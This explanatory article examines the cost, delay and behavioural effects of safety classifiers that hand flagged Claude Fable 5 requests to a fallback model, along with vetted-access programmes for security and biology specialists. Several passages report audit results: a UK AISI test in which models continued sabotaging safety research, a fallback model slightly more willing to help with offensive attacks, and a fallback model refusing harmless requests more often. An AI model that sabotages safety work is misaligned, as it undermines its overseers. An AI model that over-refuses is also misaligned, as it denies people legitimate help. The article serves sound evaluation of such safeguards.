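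In this example, Fable 5 has already cached a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A classifier flags the next question before Fable 5 produces any output, and Opus 4.8 writes a 2,000-token answer instead. Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, and $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. The question is short enough to ignore.

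| | Declined attempt | Opus 4.8 input | Opus 4.8 output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity flag, with credit | free | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Cybersecurity flag, no credit | free | $0.63 | $0.05 | $0.68 |
| Biology flag, with credit | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Biology flag, no credit | $0.10 | $0.63 | $0.05 | $0.78 |

A Fable 5 answer of the same length would have cost $0.20 if no classifier had intervened. With the credit, a flagged request costs no more than that, and the customer pays the Opus price for an Opus answer. Without the credit, the request costs three to four times as much.

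Customers who write their own retry can lose the credit fairly easily. The credit code expires after five minutes and works only for the same organisation and workspace. The retry must repeat the original instructions, messages and tool definitions exactly, and even a difference in its technical headers can cause a rejection. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists similar conditions for customers who use Claude through it. Refusals in batches, large sets of requests that a customer submits together, earn no credit.

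### Engineering work and delay

A developer who hasn't set up fallback receives an empty or unfinished answer with a refusal code. The API has no switch for a whole account or session, so the developer has to set up fallback on every request, including those from retry buttons, background jobs and any helper agents the main agent starts. Bricken and colleagues warn that a single forgotten code path will return refusals.

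If a classifier stops the model while it is writing a command, it can break an agent's software, which can't read the incomplete command. Developers who write their own retry code have to remove incomplete commands before the fallback model continues.

Fallback can also fail if the fallback model has reached its usage limit or is overloaded, in which case the API returns the original refusal. Every attempt counts towards the limits of the model that ran it, so a security company that usually sends little work to Opus 4.8 could reach that model's limit during an emergency, when it sends many requests about attacks at once.

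The delay depends on when the flag comes. If the classifier declines a request before any output, the user waits for that decision and then for the fallback model to start. Anthropic's documentation describes this added wait but doesn't give a typical length. If the flag comes while the answer is appearing on the screen, the fallback model continues from the text already there.

Customers who receive each answer in one piece can wait much longer. The servers discard the partial answer, and the fallback model starts over without it. If Fable 5 wrote for 50 seconds before the flag and Opus 4.8 then needed 60, the answer would take 110 seconds. The customer would also pay for the discarded text.

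Batches have no automatic fallback. The customer has to collect the refused items and submit them again to another model.

### The computing cost of the classifiers

The classifiers run on every request, so they add a small cost even for people who never see a flag. The system that Anthropic described in 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic estimates that the system's successor adds roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. If customers' bills rose in line with computing costs, the older classifiers would have accounted for about $19 of every $100 billed, and the newer ones for about $1.

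Most of the reduction in computation came from the two-stage design. Anthropic first replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, which needed 50% more computation. If that means 50% more than the original classifiers, the overhead would have risen to about 36%. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. A fortieth of 36% is 0.9%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure.

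The 1% overhead applies to classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which uses more compute. Fable 5's classifiers cover much more. If they sent five times as much traffic to a similar second stage, and that stage accounted for nearly all the added compute, the overhead would be about 5%. Anthropic hasn't published an overhead figure for Fable 5.

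### Behaviour after a fallback

The fallback model may also behave worse than the one the user asked for. Anthropic repeated part of its automated behavioural audit of Opus 5 with the classifiers on, running about 1,000 investigations. Falling back to Opus 4.8 worsened the results on several measures, because Opus 5 matches or outperforms the older model on almost every measure in the audit.

One of those measures is how readily a model helps with computer attacks that have no defensive use. Opus 5 scored worse on this with its safeguards on than without them, though still better than earlier models. The classifiers flagged suspicious requests and passed some of them to a model that was slightly more likely to help.

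Anthropic still considers the whole system safer and harder to exploit than Opus 5 alone. It argues that the worsening was small and that Opus 4.8 is much less capable, so its help is worth less to an attacker. The argument is reasonable, but at such low scores, as Anthropic acknowledges, the audit mostly measures how willing a model is to help rather than how much damage the help could do. Separate capability tests are needed to support the claim that Opus 4.8's help is less dangerous.

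For a harmless user, other differences matter more. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 refuses harmless requests more often than Opus 5, so a user whom a classifier flags by mistake is then more likely to be refused by the model itself. However, although Opus 5 was right more often than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, it also gave more false answers because it declined to answer less often. The audit consists largely of scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, which probably trigger the classifiers far more often than ordinary work does, so the average effect on users should be smaller than the audit suggests.

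A fallback model can behave as well as the model it replaces, or better. Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. UK AISI later tested whether models would continue a task in which they had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued in 13.6% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 0.8% and Opus 5 in 0.1%. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so on this test Opus 4.8 would have behaved better than Fable 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5 as a fallback.

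### Access for vetted specialists

Occasional fallback does little for people who work mainly in a blocked subject, because they would be using the weaker model most of the time. Anthropic's solution is to check who they are and loosen the classifiers for them, but this was mostly a plan when Fable 5 launched. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the company had given no timetable for a formal access programme, and that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, the previous model. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for a similar two-tier system.

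Anthropic now runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program, which offers security teams looser safeguards, at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models, but by November it also covered Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research, and enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government. Anthropic's product page and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) list the same price for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so approved users don't pay extra for the looser safeguards.

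Mythos 5.2 has a considerable advantage over Opus 5.5 in security. When Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 previously published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Mythos 5.1 had found 78.3%, so looser safeguards on an Opus model can help a user as much as access to a slightly older Mythos. The gap was smaller in biology, where Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%.

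Both programmes help only the users they admit. Anthropic's announcements describe access for organisations and professionals but don't give an acceptance rate or a typical waiting time. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States. The 30-day data retention that applied to Fable 5 is also the default for Mythos models, although eligible members of the cyber programme who already have an exemption can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2.

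Security workers without verification can reduce the interruptions by starting with Opus 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 also scored higher on FrontierBench, so starting with it may well be better than using Fable 5 and falling back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic considers this kind of access less risky because customers can't instruct Mythos to write an exploit. A company can use it to repair its own software,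 but a penetration tester who has to demonstrate a working attack still needs verified access.
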